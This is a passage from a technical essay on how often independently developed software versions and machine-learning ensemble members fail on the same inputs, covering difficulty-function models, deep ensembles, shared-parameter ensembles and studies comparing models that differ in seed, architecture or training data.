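Inputs on which fewer than half of the versions fail are far less harmful, but assuming that versions fail independently still gives much too optimistic a forecast. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population whose versions fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, with no more than a tenth of them failing on the same input. Using five versions reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, while independence predicts a reduction by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

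### Two recipes and two difficulty functions

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different processes, such as teams with different programming languages or testing methods. Process A has difficulty function θA and process B has θB. If one version comes from each, both fail on a given input x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

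P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose processes A and B both have the difficulties of the earlier example, but A's hard 10 per cent of inputs and B's hard 10 per cent do not overlap. Each version is as accurate as before. On each of the two hard regions, a version from A and a version from B both fail at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. On the remaining 80 per cent of inputs, the joint rate is 0.0001. The total is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.0011, less than a third of the independent rate and about a twenty-third of the rate for two versions from the same process.

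The benefit depends on where the hard inputs lie, and it shrinks quickly as the two regions begin to overlap.

| Share of all inputs that are hard for both A and B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0011 | 0.3 times |
| 1% | 0.0035 | equal |
| 5% | 0.0131 | 3.8 times |
| 10% | 0.0251 | 7.2 times |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent). If half of each hard region is shared, two versions from different processes fail together almost four times as often as independent versions would, but only about half as often as two versions from the same process.

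The mean of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square gives

E[θAθB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])/2.

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than AA and BB pairs do on average. Mixing cannot hurt when those two pairs are equally good, but it can when one process is much better. Suppose A fails with probability 0.01 on every input and B has the difficulties from the earlier example. Two versions of A then fail together with probability 0.0001. An AB pair does so with probability 0.00059, about six times as often, even though its covariance is zero and its failures are therefore independent.

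For systems that fail only when every version fails, Littlewood and Miller prove that, other things being equal, it is best to use all the available processes and spread the versions evenly among them. With five versions and three processes, A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no such simple rule for a majority vote among three versions, where variety could hurt. Suppose versions from A and B always fail on one tenth of inputs, those from B and C on a different tenth, and those from A and C on another, with no failures elsewhere. Each version is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs, but a vote among one version from each process is wrong on 30 per cent. A vote among three versions from A would be wrong on only 20 per cent.

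Negative correlation seems to be rare outside constructed examples. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data, but found a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the latter case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

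A partial gain is more typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems and simulated majority votes among the results. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt. The calculation of the expected gain treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. Some of the shortfall is therefore the effect that Eckhardt and Lee describe, and would appear even if the programs were drawn independently.

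### Training runs as draws from a recipe

In machine learning, the development process is the recipe r, and training with a random seed s draws one model from that process. The difficulty function θᵣ(x) is the probability, over seeds, that training with recipe r produces a model that fails on x. The Eckhardt–Lee formula applies to two members trained with the same recipe and different seeds. If their recipes differ in architecture, objective or data, the Littlewood–Miller formula applies instead.

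The central assumption of independence is safer for seeds than for programmers. Programmers may read the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson sent corrections to all of them whenever a question revealed a flaw in the specification. Independently chosen seeds carry no information about one another, so if the recipe is fixed, including the exact training set, two runs fail independently on any given input. Any excess of joint failures across inputs then comes entirely from variation in the inputs' difficulty.

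The difficulty function θ(x) is also easier to measure for small neural networks than for conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate it for real software, because that would take many independently developed programs, but a researcher can train a small network many times. If k of n trained networks fail on x, then k/n estimates θ(x), and the fraction of pairs of networks that both fail, k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), estimates θ(x)². Training the largest models repeatedly is still too expensive to be practical.

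When θᵣ(x) = 1, every model trained with recipe r fails on x, whatever its seed, so adding more models from that recipe cannot help. A new recipe helps only to the extent that its difficulty function is lower at x. Inputs that are hard for every recipe, such as blurred photographs, raise the covariance even between models that have little in common.

All these averages depend on which inputs arrive and how often. In the first example, raising the share of hard inputs from 10 to 20 per cent roughly doubles the joint failure rate of two seeds, to 0.0501, even though the models and θ stay the same. A joint rate measured on one test set may therefore be wrong where the mix of inputs differs.

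The formulas also describe the average over many draws, and a particular pair can be far from that average. Suppose the hard 10 per cent of inputs are cars in fields. Half of all seeds produce a classifier that relies on highways and fails on all of these inputs, while the other half produce classifiers that get them all right. In one pair in four, both members rely on highways, and their joint failure rate is about 0.1. For the rest it is about 0.0001. Alternatively, each seed might produce a classifier that fails on its own random half of the hard inputs, and nearly every pair would then have a joint rate close to 0.025. Both cases have the same difficulty function and the same average, 0.0251, but training several models and picking a good pair would be worthwhile only in the first.

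The only way to find out how often two finished models fail together is to test them on the same inputs. This takes a lot of labelled data when joint failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give a calculation for a single system that can also be applied to a pair. It shows that being 99 per cent confident that two models fail together on fewer than one input in 10,000 requires testing them on about 46,000 randomly chosen inputs without a joint failure.

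## Neural networks that differ only in their random seed

A deep ensemble consists of neural networks that share an architecture and training procedure and differ only in their random seeds, so its diversity is purely parametric. Changing the seed gives a network almost entirely different parameters and noticeably different predictions. Even so, one larger network would often achieve nearly everything that averaging several of these networks does.

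### How a deep ensemble is made

Practitioners had long used ensembles of neural networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to estimate how far a network's predictions can be trusted. Their method starts M copies of one architecture from different random parameters, shuffles the training data separately for each copy, trains the copies independently and averages their output probabilities. They recommended five members. (They also described an optional step, adversarial training, which adds training examples altered slightly in a direction that is likely to raise the network's error.)

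Every member trains on the full dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse. A random resample of N examples, drawn with replacement, misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.37 for large N, so each network would train on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Decision trees need the resampling to differ, but neural networks already differ because training from different starting parameters leads to different solutions.

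Ten years later, five is still a common size. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports diminishing returns beyond five networks, while training compute and storage grow in proportion to M. The variance formula for averages shows why. For squared error, averaging five networks removes four fifths of the variance that comes from the seed, and five more remove only another tenth.

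### How different the members are

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined what the seed changes by training three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. The parameter vectors from two runs of the same network with different seeds were almost perpendicular, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.

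Two networks with perpendicular parameters may still behave alike, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the function. Fort and colleagues therefore also measured disagreement, the share of test images that two networks label differently. The final networks from different training runs disagreed much more than snapshots from a single run, which mostly agreed.

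They then compared networks trained from new seeds with variants that take less compute to produce, such as those made by adding random noise to one trained network's parameters or switching off some of its units. They divided each network's disagreement by its error rate, because less accurate networks have more chances to disagree. At a given accuracy, networks from new seeds were more diverse than any of these variants, and the gap widened with harder problems and stronger networks. This supports training from scratch over perturbing one trained network, but it does not show how a new seed compares with a new architecture or new data.

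Researchers often picture the training objective as a landscape over all parameter values, with separate basins of low error. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), the members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins. The runs must separate early for this to happen, because beyond some point early in training, runs that continue from the same parameters with different batch orders end at solutions joined by a straight path of low error. Members that share their early training can therefore differ less from one another.

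### Several networks or one larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this diversity gives an ensemble any special ability by comparing ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. In one test, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a standard image architecture, with one wider network of a related design. The two had nearly the same Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

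For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a later set collected by the same procedure. This is about as similar as the improvements of two equally accurate ensembles would be, so the ensemble and the wider network were mostly fixing the same mistakes.

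They also tested the belief that ensembles are more robust when the data change. Among single networks, accuracy on the original dataset closely predicts accuracy on a shifted one, so a method adds robustness only if its accuracy on the shifted data is higher than that trend predicts. Deep ensembles were more accurate on shifted data than their individual members, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on the original data predicted. Trend lines fitted separately to ensembles and to single models had coefficients within 1 per cent of each other. Ensembles of mixed architectures also followed the trend.

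Abe and colleagues still regard deep ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their experiments covered image classifiers, and they warn that the results may not carry over to ensembles of weaker models such as decision trees.

### The infinite-ensemble theorem

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study random-feature regressors, simplified models that resemble a neural network in which only the last layer learns. Each model draws D random features, which are fixed functions of the input such as max(0, ω·x) with a random vector ω. It predicts

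h(x) = (1/√D) [θ₁φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_Dφ(ω_D, x)],

where φ(ωᵢ, x) is the i-th feature and training adjusts only the weights θᵢ. The model is overparameterised, meaning that D exceeds the number of training points N. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Now let D grow without limit. Chance differences between draws of features average out, and the prediction approaches

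h_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here y lists the training labels, K contains the average product of the features at every pair of training points, and k(x) contains the same average for each training point paired with x. The formula depends on the training data and the distribution of the features, but no longer on the particular features drawn for a model.

An ensemble instead keeps D fixed and averages many models, each with its own random features and the same training data. Its limit is the expected prediction of one such model. Dern and colleagues write this as h_∞(x) plus a correction term, and argue that the correction is zero. Their theorem then states that an infinite ensemble of overparameterised models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Besides an invertible K, it assumes that extreme feature values are rare enough and that the features never become redundant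 on the training points. (Features of the form max(0, ω·x) break the second condition, but close approximations to them satisfy it.)

These conditions do not guarantee exact equality. In a small example with one training point, labeled 1, each random feature is one of two kinds with equal probability. The first kind is 1 at both the training point and a test point, and the second is 2 at the training point and 0 at the test point. Models with two features predict 1, 0.2 or 0 at the test point, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so their average prediction is 0.35, while the infinitely wide model predicts 0.2. With ten features per model, the ensemble's average falls to 0.22.

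The equality is exact when the features have a joint Gaussian distribution, as earlier work assumed. For other features, it is safer to treat the theorem as an approximation that improves with width. In a simulation with six training points, Dern and colleagues found no visible difference between the average of 10,000 models and the infinitely wide model. They also show that with a small penalty on large weights, which practitioners often add, the two predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty.

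Similarly, a smaller ensemble of M models with D features each should have about the same error as one model with MD features. Their expected predictions are roughly the same. Averaging M models divides the variance by M, and making one model M times wider also divides it by roughly M.

An infinite ensemble removes the variance due to the random features but keeps the bias of the infinitely wide model, so it is wrong wherever that model is wrong. But when the models have fewer features than training points, averaging acts as regularisation, which smooths the predictions and can make the ensemble generalise better.

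The theorem does not prove that trained deep networks behave this way, because a random-feature model keeps the features it drew, whereas a deep network learns its features and may learn different ones from different seeds. The theorem also covers only averaged predictions in regression, not majority votes or ensembles whose members differ in architecture or data. Dern and colleagues did find that ensembles of ordinary neural networks predicted California house prices about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters, which is useful evidence but comes from one small task.

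### Members with even less diversity

Some ensembles save memory by sharing parameters among their members, which can remove most of the diversity that new seeds provide. BatchEnsemble, for example, stores a single weight matrix W for each layer. Each member has its own number for every row and every column, and multiplies each entry of W by the numbers for that entry's row and column. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a BatchEnsemble of four needs 1,008,000.

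*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and a single network, all using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It measures disagreement as the entropy (uncertainty) of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, heavily corrupted images | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, corrupted |
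|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble was no more accurate than a single network, and its members hardly ever disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that its members can reach only a vanishingly small part of the parameter combinations available to separate networks. The proof alone doesn't show that the members behave alike, since a small set of parameter combinations can still produce very different functions. A test on handwritten digits gives more direct evidence: four BatchEnsemble members ended with nearly identical weights and predictions, while separately trained networks differed in both.

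The original BatchEnsemble study reported better results with larger networks and much longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the size of those networks explains much of the gain, but they did not repeat the experiments at that scale.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model have a similar problem. In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT with 20 seeds and evaluated ensembles of five. The seed set the initial values of a small new output layer, the order of the data and the units that dropout switched off. All other parameters started at the same pretrained values, which fine-tuning tends to change very little.

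Combining five copies raised the average score from 83.5 to 84.3 on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and from 88.4 to 89.0 on a task of rating how similar two sentences are. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work with another language model, T5, in which ensembles of separately pretrained models did much better than ensembles of fine-tuned copies on almost every task.

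Making the copies differ more had mixed results. Training each copy on a random 90 per cent of the paraphrase data increased the gain from combining them to 1.3 points, but it made the copies worse, and the ensemble reached only 84.2. A better method removed a different 30 per cent of the parameters from each copy before fine-tuning, which brought the ensemble to 85.1. On four other tasks, however, the pruned copies were less accurate than the full model, and their ensembles often did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

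### When the seed matters more

Networks with the same average accuracy can behave very differently on particular kinds of input. The evidence so far suggests that a seed changes little of importance, but most of that evidence comes from average accuracy.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models may rely on different cues, so their performance can differ when the input distribution changes.

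They contrast this with structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong cue. In one reported case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely heavily on the ink. The marks may have reflected information missing from the image, so using them was the best way to score well on such data. Any seed should lead to much the same defect. In an underspecified problem, the right cue would score just as well as the wrong one, and some seeds may produce a model that uses the right cue.

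A structural failure means that the difficulty function θ(x) is close to 1 on the affected inputs, where adding seeds cannot help. With underspecification, θ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and a vote among many seeds helps only on inputs where most of them succeed. Where most seeds fail, it is better to find one that succeeds, which requires testing on those inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues ran such stress tests on models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records. Some tests compared a model's performance across groups of people or types of input. Others changed the source of the data, or altered an input in a controlled way and checked the output. In every application, they found that models whose training differed only in choices such as the seed had similar results on ordinary held-out data but different results on the stress tests.

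This is compatible with the findings of Abe and colleagues, who measured how well ensembles did on whole datasets. Such measurements can hide differences, because two networks trained from different seeds can have the same accuracy on a shifted dataset as a whole and still fail on different groups within it.

A seed can even determine which algorithm a network learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to track three or five objects through a long series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combines the pairs, and continues in this way, so eight rearrangements take three rounds. The second starts by working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the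 possible arrangements, and then identifies the correct one among those left by a similar process of combination.

Both methods appeared even when runs differed only in the order of the training data. The choice had consequences. Networks that used the first method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, although all of them failed beyond some length. (The evidence for the two methods comes from internal measurements that match what each would produce, which does not prove that the networks follow it in every detail.)

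Architecture and starting parameters most influenced which method a network learned, while size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models, another family of transformers, tended to learn the first method when pretrained and the second when trained from scratch. Li, Guo and Andreas also steered networks to the second method by training them to report odd or even before the main task, and to the first by starting with artificial documents that had a few recurring topics.

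The training recipe therefore determines how likely a run is to learn each method, and the seed determines which one it learns. Two GPT-2 runs have roughly an even chance of learning different methods, while two runs from the same pretrained Pythia model will usually learn the same one. New seeds might be enough to get both methods into an ensemble of GPT-2 models, but an ensemble trained from that Pythia model would probably need a change of recipe.

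### Why agreement is a poor measure of uncertainty

Members of a deep ensemble that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, as the ambiguity decomposition showed. Their agreement is therefore not always a reason for confidence, though people often treat it as one and treat disagreement as a warning.

For a classifier, let U be one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is 0 when the classifier is certain, and 0.5 when it gives two classes equal chances. Abe and colleagues split the uncertainty of an ensemble as follows:

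U of the average = average U of the members + variance among the members.

If one network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42, of which 0.34 comes from the individual networks and 0.08 from their disagreement. If the photograph shows a van but every network gives "car" a probability of 0.99, the uncertainty is only 0.02 and the disagreement is zero.

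Ensemble members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, but Abe and colleagues found that almost all of this increase goes together with greater uncertainty in the individual networks. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount, so disagreement added no separate signal that an image was unfamiliar.

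Results on random-feature models suggest that the variance among models instead indicates how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. If the average of many models is close to the infinitely wide model, then the variance among them is close to the expected squared distance between one model and that wide model. With Gaussian features, this variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but Dern and colleagues show that this proportionality does not hold for features in general.

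Bayesian methods do not solve the problem either. Bayesian inference gives each setting of a model's parameters a posterior probability, proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the observed data. If one of the settings matches the true relationship, the posterior will normally concentrate on it as more data arrives. If none does, the model is misspecified, and the posterior concentrates on the wrong setting that fits best.

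Two models of a fair coin start with equal weight. One gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the posterior odds are (0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰ to (0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰, or about 790 to 1 in favour of the 0.4 model, and they grow without limit with more tosses. Bayesian averaging therefore ends up putting almost all the weight on 0.4, which is wrong, although weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give exactly 0.5.

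Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make the same contrast. Bayesian model averaging gradually selects the single best model in its class, whereas an ensemble combines models and can represent something that none of them can alone. They therefore expected ensembles to do better when the true model is outside the class. But if the candidates had been 0.6 and 0.7, no average of them could have reached 0.5.

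More data can also make a misspecified model look more certain. Suppose a Bayesian fits straight lines to y = x², as in the earlier example, assuming random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 data points, the plausible lines all pass close to 1/3 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, but the true value is 1. The lines agree because there is enough data to identify the best line precisely, but their spread does not include the error from fitting a line to a curve.

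Some researchers interpret deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages over several basins. Abe and colleagues take no position on that interpretation, but they warn against treating the members as true samples from a posterior. Even the spread of true posterior samples would leave out errors shared by the whole model class.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested RWM-U, a system that learns to predict the movements of a four-legged robot so that another program can learn to control the robot in simulation. RWM-U makes five predictions at each step and penalises actions on which the five disagree. Singh notes that this disagreement can capture at most the error from uncertainty about the parameters, not the error from random noise or an inadequate model.

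The design of the five predictors also limits how much they can disagree. They share one large trunk and differ only in their small output sections, so 89 per cent of each predictor's parameters are common to all five. If the trunk loses a piece of information about the robot, none of the five predictors can use it.

Disagreement among the released model's five predictors ranked errors well. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 over 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. But the disagreement was far too small. Only 4.6 per cent of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 per cent expected from a well-calibrated Gaussian forecast. This was partly because the system feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors after every step, so their differences cannot build up. Letting each predictor continue from its own output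 raised the share to 33 per cent.

Singh then trained five complete models separately and compared them with five that shared a trunk. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to spread improved by a factor of 2.0, but the test data had only four independent stretches. A second comparison, on 20 stretches, used ensembles of three separate models and found a factor of 1.8. Separate training may not explain the whole improvement, because the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When capacity was matched, the gain was still 1.8 but too small for that comparison to detect reliably. The study used only one robot with one gait and did not test whether better estimates would produce a better controller.

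Training the models separately narrowed the gap between spread and error one step ahead, before errors could accumulate, but did not close it. The squared error was 2.6 times what the spread implied for the five separate models, compared with 7.6 times for the models with a shared trunk. A shared trunk cannot explain the gap that remained for the separate models, but they still had the same design and training data.

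## Changing one ingredient at a time

Changing the random seed doesn't change the training recipe. To learn how changing the recipe affects a model's errors, a researcher would ideally change one ingredient, such as the architecture, keep everything else fixed, and compare models that are about equally accurate. Few experiments meet all these conditions, but a 2021 comparison of image classifiers and a 2026 comparison of language models come close.

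### A ladder of image classifiers

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose one base model, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, and paired it with each of the others. They sorted the partners by how much their training differed from the base model's.

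The closest partner differs only in its random seed. The next partners differ in hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the amount of dropout. After them are networks with other architectures, including vision transformers, which use attention in place of convolutions, and then networks with a different training objective. The most distant partners were trained on different and usually much larger datasets. For the main comparison, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept only the 50 partners with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent.

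They measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. They also combined each pair by rescaling each model's confidence to match its accuracy and then averaging the two models' scores. When the models disagree, the more confident one usually determines the answer.

| What differs from the base model | Partners | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the combined pair |
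|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

Changing the hyperparameters helped little more than changing the random seed. Changing the architecture helped somewhat more, though its range of results overlaps with the ranges just below and above it. The best partner for the base model was ALIGN, a model trained to match images with their captions. Alone, ALIGN was right on 75.5 per cent of the images, slightly fewer than the base model, but the two together reached 83.4 per cent.

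The gain came from fewer shared errors and from better results when the models disagreed. Given the accuracies, the figures imply that the base model and its reseeded copy were both wrong on about 19 per cent of images, compared with about 13 per cent for the base model and ALIGN. When only one model was right, averaging gave the correct answer roughly six times in ten for the reseeded pair and eight times in ten for the pair with ALIGN.

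To explain why disagreements were settled better, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the confidence of ResNet-50 with that of CLIP-S, another model trained on captioned images. Each model tended to be more confident than the other on images that only it got right. Two ResNet-50 models trained from different seeds showed no such pattern.

CLIP-S and ResNet-50 also specialised in different classes: CLIP-S was better at human-made objects, and ResNet-50 at animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP-S's strengths come from its training images, which were collected separately from ImageNet and in a very different way. EfficientNet-B3, which differs from the base model in architecture, specialised more than a model trained from a new seed, but not in any particular group of classes. Giving each model more weight on its stronger classes raised the pair's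 accuracy only from 80.42 to 80.45 per cent, presumably because the models' confidence already reflected their strengths.

Even a much weaker model could help. Adding a version of CLIP-S with an accuracy of 63 per cent raised ResNet-50 to about 78 per cent, slightly more than a second seed did. But averaging in a weak model can also make the result worse, as it did with the straight lines and V-shapes. Adding ResNet-50 to a more accurate model lowered accuracy from 90.2 to 89.0 per cent.

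How much a partner helps also depends on what the other model has already learned. ALIGN raised EfficientNet-B3 from 80.9 to 84.9 per cent, but raised BiT-1k only from 82.9 to 83.2. BiT-1k had already trained on a very large collection of other photographs, which may be why ALIGN helped it less.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors of the most differently trained models as uncorrelated, which is too strong. If ALIGN and the base model had erred independently, exactly one of them would have been right on 36 per cent of images and both would have been wrong on about 6 per cent. The actual figures were 23 and 13 per cent.

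### What changes at the top of the ladder

The upper steps often change more than one ingredient. When the objective changed, the architecture and hyperparameters often changed to suit it. For the models trained on other data, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used whatever objective, architecture and settings gave the best performance. Three of the four such models in the main comparison are versions of CLIP and ALIGN, which differ from the base model in objective as well as data.

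The remaining dataset partner, ViT-S/16, is a vision transformer trained with ordinary labels on a larger version of ImageNet. Its error inconsistency was 12.5 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet. In this one comparison, training on more data of a similar kind did not make the errors more different.

The labels may matter as much as the photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested four networks, each with and without further training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The versions without this training chose an ImageNet class either by comparing the image with the class names or by translating from the labels of their original dataset. The last column of the table divides the observed inconsistency with ResNet-50 by the inconsistency that independent errors would produce at the same accuracies.

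| Network | Fitted to ImageNet labels? | Accuracy | Error inconsistency | Share of the independent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | Yes | 75.7% | 16.9% | 46% |
| CLIP-S | No | 63.3% | 26.8% | 62% |
| CLIP-L | Yes | 85.0% | 16.4% | 52% |
| CLIP-L | No | 76.6% | 21.4% | 60% |
| ALIGN | Yes | 84.7% | 16.8% | 53% |
| ALIGN | No | 75.5% | 23.0% | 63% |
| BiT | Yes | 82.9% | 15.9% | 49% |
| BiT | No | 65.6% | 27.4% | 66% |

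In all four cases, the version fitted to ImageNet's labels made errors more like those of ResNet-50. BiT learned from ordinary labels, not captions, so a large difference does not require an unusual objective. Part of the effect could be an artefact, because matching one set of class names to another introduces its own mistakes. The comparison suggests that shared labels make errors more alike, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the extra training photographs.

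All of these models date from 2021 or earlier. The closest recent follow-up is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which examines how widely a model's object representations recur in other models. It isolates individual ingredients better. One group contains 25 ResNet-50 models trained on the same images for different visual tasks, and another contains seven CLIP models that differ only in their training data. No single ingredient accounted for how widely the representations recurred. Among four other models that differed only in training data, the one trained solely on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

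That study measured representations, not errors, so it neither replicates nor contradicts the ladder. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues themselves found that a common measure of similarity between representations poorly tracked how much models' errors overlap.

The effect of one ingredient can also depend on the others. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026) compares five networks pretrained on ImageNet with EVA-X-S, a model pretrained on chest X-rays. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above one without it. EVA-X-S scored 0.798 with the training settings used for the other networks, 0.017 below the ensemble of those five. With its own settings it scored about 0.828, about 0.013 above that ensemble. It stayed ahead when the other networks were trained with those settings too, so testing only the original settings would have led to the wrong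 conclusion about pretraining.

### Varying only the architecture

*Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) provides older but better-controlled evidence on the effect of architecture alone. Its method trains a large pool of networks with different architectures on the same data, using the same training procedure. It then builds an ensemble greedily, at each step adding the network that most reduces the ensemble's loss on separate validation images. One version of the method samples the architectures at random, while another evolves them by making small changes to networks that already work well together.

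Zaidi and colleagues trained five architectures with 20 seeds each and plotted how similar the networks' predictions were. Networks with the same architecture clustered together, so changing the architecture changed the predictions more than changing the seed did, even though all five were convolutional networks from one family of designs.

The gain in accuracy on ordinary images was small. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of ten different architectures had an error of 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.7 to 10.8 per cent for ensembles of ten seeds of a single good architecture. On heavily corrupted images, the error was 37 to 38 per cent for the mixed ensembles and 41 per cent for the best ensemble of seeds. (Zaidi and colleagues used corrupted validation images to choose the members of the mixed ensembles, and the architecture of that seed ensemble too, though the test corruptions were of other types.)

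Zaidi and colleagues ran a stricter test using a catalogue of 15,625 architectures that other researchers had already trained, which let them pick the one with the lowest validation loss. With three members, an ensemble of that architecture had an error of 7.2 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, against 7.6 or 7.7 for the mixed ensembles. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mixed ensembles did better, with an error of about 23 per cent against 26.

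Greedy selection alone could have explained these gains, since an ordinary deep ensemble doesn't select its members. Zaidi and colleagues therefore also built seed ensembles by selecting networks from a large pool. This improved the seed ensembles, but on Tiny ImageNet, another image dataset, the mixed ensembles were still better when each method could train 400 networks in total.

Mixing architectures did not always increase disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate, adjusted for error rates, was 0.94 to 0.95 for the mixed ensembles. For ensembles that varied only the random seed, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 depending on the architecture, so changing the seed could produce as much disagreement as mixing ten architectures.

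In some applications, even a wide range of designs makes almost no difference. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compares six brain-scan classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and two large models with different pretraining. All six misclassified the same 52 of 1,600 test images. The best ensemble misclassified 68 and was not significantly better than the best single model. Even a perfect rule for choosing among the models could have corrected only 16 more. The models may share a weakness on those 52 scans, or the scans may be unreadable or mislabelled.

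### Replacing attention in a language model

Language models allow a larger change of architecture. In a transformer, attention lets the model look directly at any earlier word in the text. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it at every word. Mamba, a family of state-space models, and Pythia, a family of transformers, were both trained on a large collection of text called the Pile, and they use the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces.

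Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, used this overlap to form five pairs of similarly sized models, from Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M up to two models with 2.8 billion parameters each. They wanted to find out which errors change when a state-space component replaces attention.

They first asked the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Two people marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Each model answered three questions correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions.

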